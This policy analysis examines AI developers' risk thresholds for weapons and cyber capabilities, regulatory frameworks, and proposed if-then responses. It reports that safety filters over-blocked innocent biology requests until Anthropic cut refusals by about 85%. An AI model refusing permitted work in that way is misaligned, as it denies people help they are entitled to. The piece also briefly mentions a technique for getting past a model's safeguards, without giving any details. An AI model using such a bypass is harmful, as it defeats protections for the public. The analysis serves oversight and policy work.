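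If a model needs five abilities to cross a threshold, and testers are 80% sure that it has each one, they can be only about 33% sure that it has all five, assuming those judgements are independent. A developer whose rule is to act only when a crossing is likely would then do nothing, while one whose rule is to act unless it can rule out a crossing would add precautions immediately.

Anthropic has used both standards. In October 2024 it began to require a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not make that case for the known-weapons threshold, so it introduced stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). A year later it found that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold but was "near the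 border", which would have been hard to describe as "sufficiently far" under the 2024 requirement.

Precautionary activation is the best reply to the charge of bias, and the Mythos 5 filters show that a company may act even after finding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. But precautions that don't follow from a threshold are easier to withdraw. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. It wanted to block fewer innocent requests, which is a good reason. The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in its risk reports, but outsiders can't compare this change with a rule made in advance.

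The LessWrong post proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, so that partial evidence would count in favour of acting. A developer would commit in advance to precautions triggered by measurable results, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it.

Google DeepMind already does something similar by setting "alert thresholds" below its main ones. Some of its 2025 models reached them, which led to further testing or precautions. But every additional level needs a cut-off, and the companies would choose those too. Levels that are too low would also bring back the kind of false alarms that Anthropic was trying to reduce.

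### Outside checks on the Mythos 5.1 finding

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but they criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, which depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts. Only three, for example, gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

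The reviewers also thought one automated test might have understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people the model competed against had two to ten times its resources. If so, a larger budget might raise the model's score, and Anthropic could check this cheaply.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other dangers. The reviewers had only the public material, so their agreement is some reassurance about Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't show whether the unpublished results support the finding.

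Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors, must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks.

A full external review is compulsory only if a model has reached the separate threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model could therefore cross both weapons thresholds without requiring this review. The trust gained the power to request one in April 2026, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not used that power. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year, but only on whether it followed its procedures.

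The company can also change the policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Some changes removed commitments. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it introduced its stronger protections, Anthropic stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from many users getting past the filters, so a few employees capable of theft would hardly change the risk.

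The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because pausing while less careful companies continued could make the world less safe. This argument is serious, but any developer could make it, so it also supports rules that apply to all developers.

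Outsiders know about these revisions because Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes. Companies also need to correct thresholds that turn out to be badly worded. An independent body with no product to release could make those corrections.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its framework. The UK's AI Security Institute considered this judgement consistent with its own tests on simulated networks.

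In the April 2025 framework, a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development, when a thief or a dishonest employee could already misuse the model. A model's rating is not a reliable indication of how much access people will have. OpenAI released both models with cyber safeguards despite their "Critical" rating, while Anthropic restricted a model that it said had not crossed its threshold.

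OpenAI's rating also shows that companies don't always interpret uncertain evidence in their own favour, perhaps because cyber evidence is harder to dispute. A computer can check whether a model got into a network. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that AI's biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure, and that the cyber threshold was better defined before models reached it.

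Governments can also act without waiting for a company's rating. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards had prompted US export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both available again by 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

### What laws and agreements require

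Public rules cover many of the same harms as company policies, but the duties they impose vary greatly. Most rules require developers to assess and disclose risks, and few set a limit on acceptable risk.

| Rule | Misuse it covers | Main duties for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and powerful automated cyber attacks | Tell the government about training, security and red-teaming results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
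| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Severe risks, which each company defines | Publish thresholds, and don't develop or release a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below them | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The same four kinds of weapon, and large-scale cyber attacks | Assess and reduce risks, use outside evaluators in many cases, report serious incidents | Voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with binding law |
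| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Expert-level assistance" with the same weapons, and cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Terrorists' access to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and cyber attacks | Guidance on safeguards, including the screening of training data | Not binding |

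The executive order's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for biological models was lower because a small specialised model might be dangerous. CSET's *AI and biorisk* notes that the order also required screening of synthetic DNA for federally funded research.

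The Seoul commitments come closest to a true risk threshold. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The commitments do not require a common limit, so companies could meet them with very different ones. In a separate statement at the summit, ministers referred to models that help "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, continuing the emphasis at Bletchley.

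The European code's weapons category covers accidents as well as attacks, so applying it does not require proof of what a user wanted. Companies that sign the code must decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept and explain why. The European Commission's AI Office can question their choices, and the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act are compulsory.

California's law applies the same figures as Anthropic's draft to the harm from a single incident. The figures determine which risks a developer must address in its framework, but they don't prohibit a model that poses such a risk. The law's wording on cyber attacks is also narrow, because it applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, people chose the targets and reviewed the results. An attack like that might cause enormous damage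 and still fall outside this part of the definition.

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it, bringing it closer to California's law.

China's framework describes the weapons danger as a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities. It refers to extremists and terrorists obtaining knowledge from AI, so it describes misuse under a different name. In the British scheme, "loss of control" means a system acting against people's wishes. Negotiators who compared only the headings could easily misunderstand one another.

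### The White House Accord and the proposals in Congress

President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) objected that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

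The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits could partly address the criticism that companies grade themselves, but unless the standards include common thresholds, an auditor may only be able to check whether a company followed its own thresholds.

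*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

The proposals differ in when the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time given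 how much models changed during 2026.

In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed mandatory rules. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for certain catastrophic risks and publish the findings, and a government agency could intervene if the findings were bad. Such an agency could overrule a company's judgment about its own threshold, but it would need staff able to interpret evidence as uncertain as that for Mythos 5.

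### Responses agreed in advance

Panjabi proposes agreeing on triggers before an emergency. In 2023 he had to decide whether to alert President Biden after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that the sign of a possible pandemic would be sustained spread between people. They found no evidence of it, so he advised waiting.

For AI, he suggested watching for three things: someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert, an order for a dangerous DNA sequence designed by AI, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the practical experience that dangerous work requires. He paired these with independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing designs, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. These measures are sensible, but they are better described as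 preparation than as a response, because most of them would have to exist already for anyone to notice the trigger.

RAND researchers have worked on a similar idea for biological AI tools. An earlier workshop, described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, found strong support for "if-then" rules that connect a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen beforehand. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (8 December 2026), Lee and five co-authors developed this into a framework. They identify hazardous capabilities that such tools might gain, set a risk threshold for each and match it with policy responses, including steps officials can take before a tool reaches the threshold.

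In a hypothetical example, research funders and DNA suppliers agree in advance how to respond if independent tests find that a protein-design tool's suggestions succeed in the laboratory far more often than those of earlier tools. The funders would then require the tool's developer to check users' identities, and the suppliers would start screening for that kind of design, without anyone needing to negotiate after the result came in.

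Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in biological tools, and that current rules can't respond to new dangers anywhere near real time. These tools fall outside much of the system described above. University researchers build many of them with far less computing power than California's legal threshold for frontier AI, and the European code covers only general-purpose models.

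An if-then rule would also make it harder to move a threshold quietly, particularly if several organisations had to agree to the change. But it would not remove the kind of uncertainty found in the Mythos findings. Someone would have to pay for the tests, keep them up to date and decide whether an ambiguous result counts. Many biological tools are also free to download, so by the time a test shows that one is dangerous, it may be too late to restrict access. The response would then depend on later barriers, such as the screening of DNA orders.
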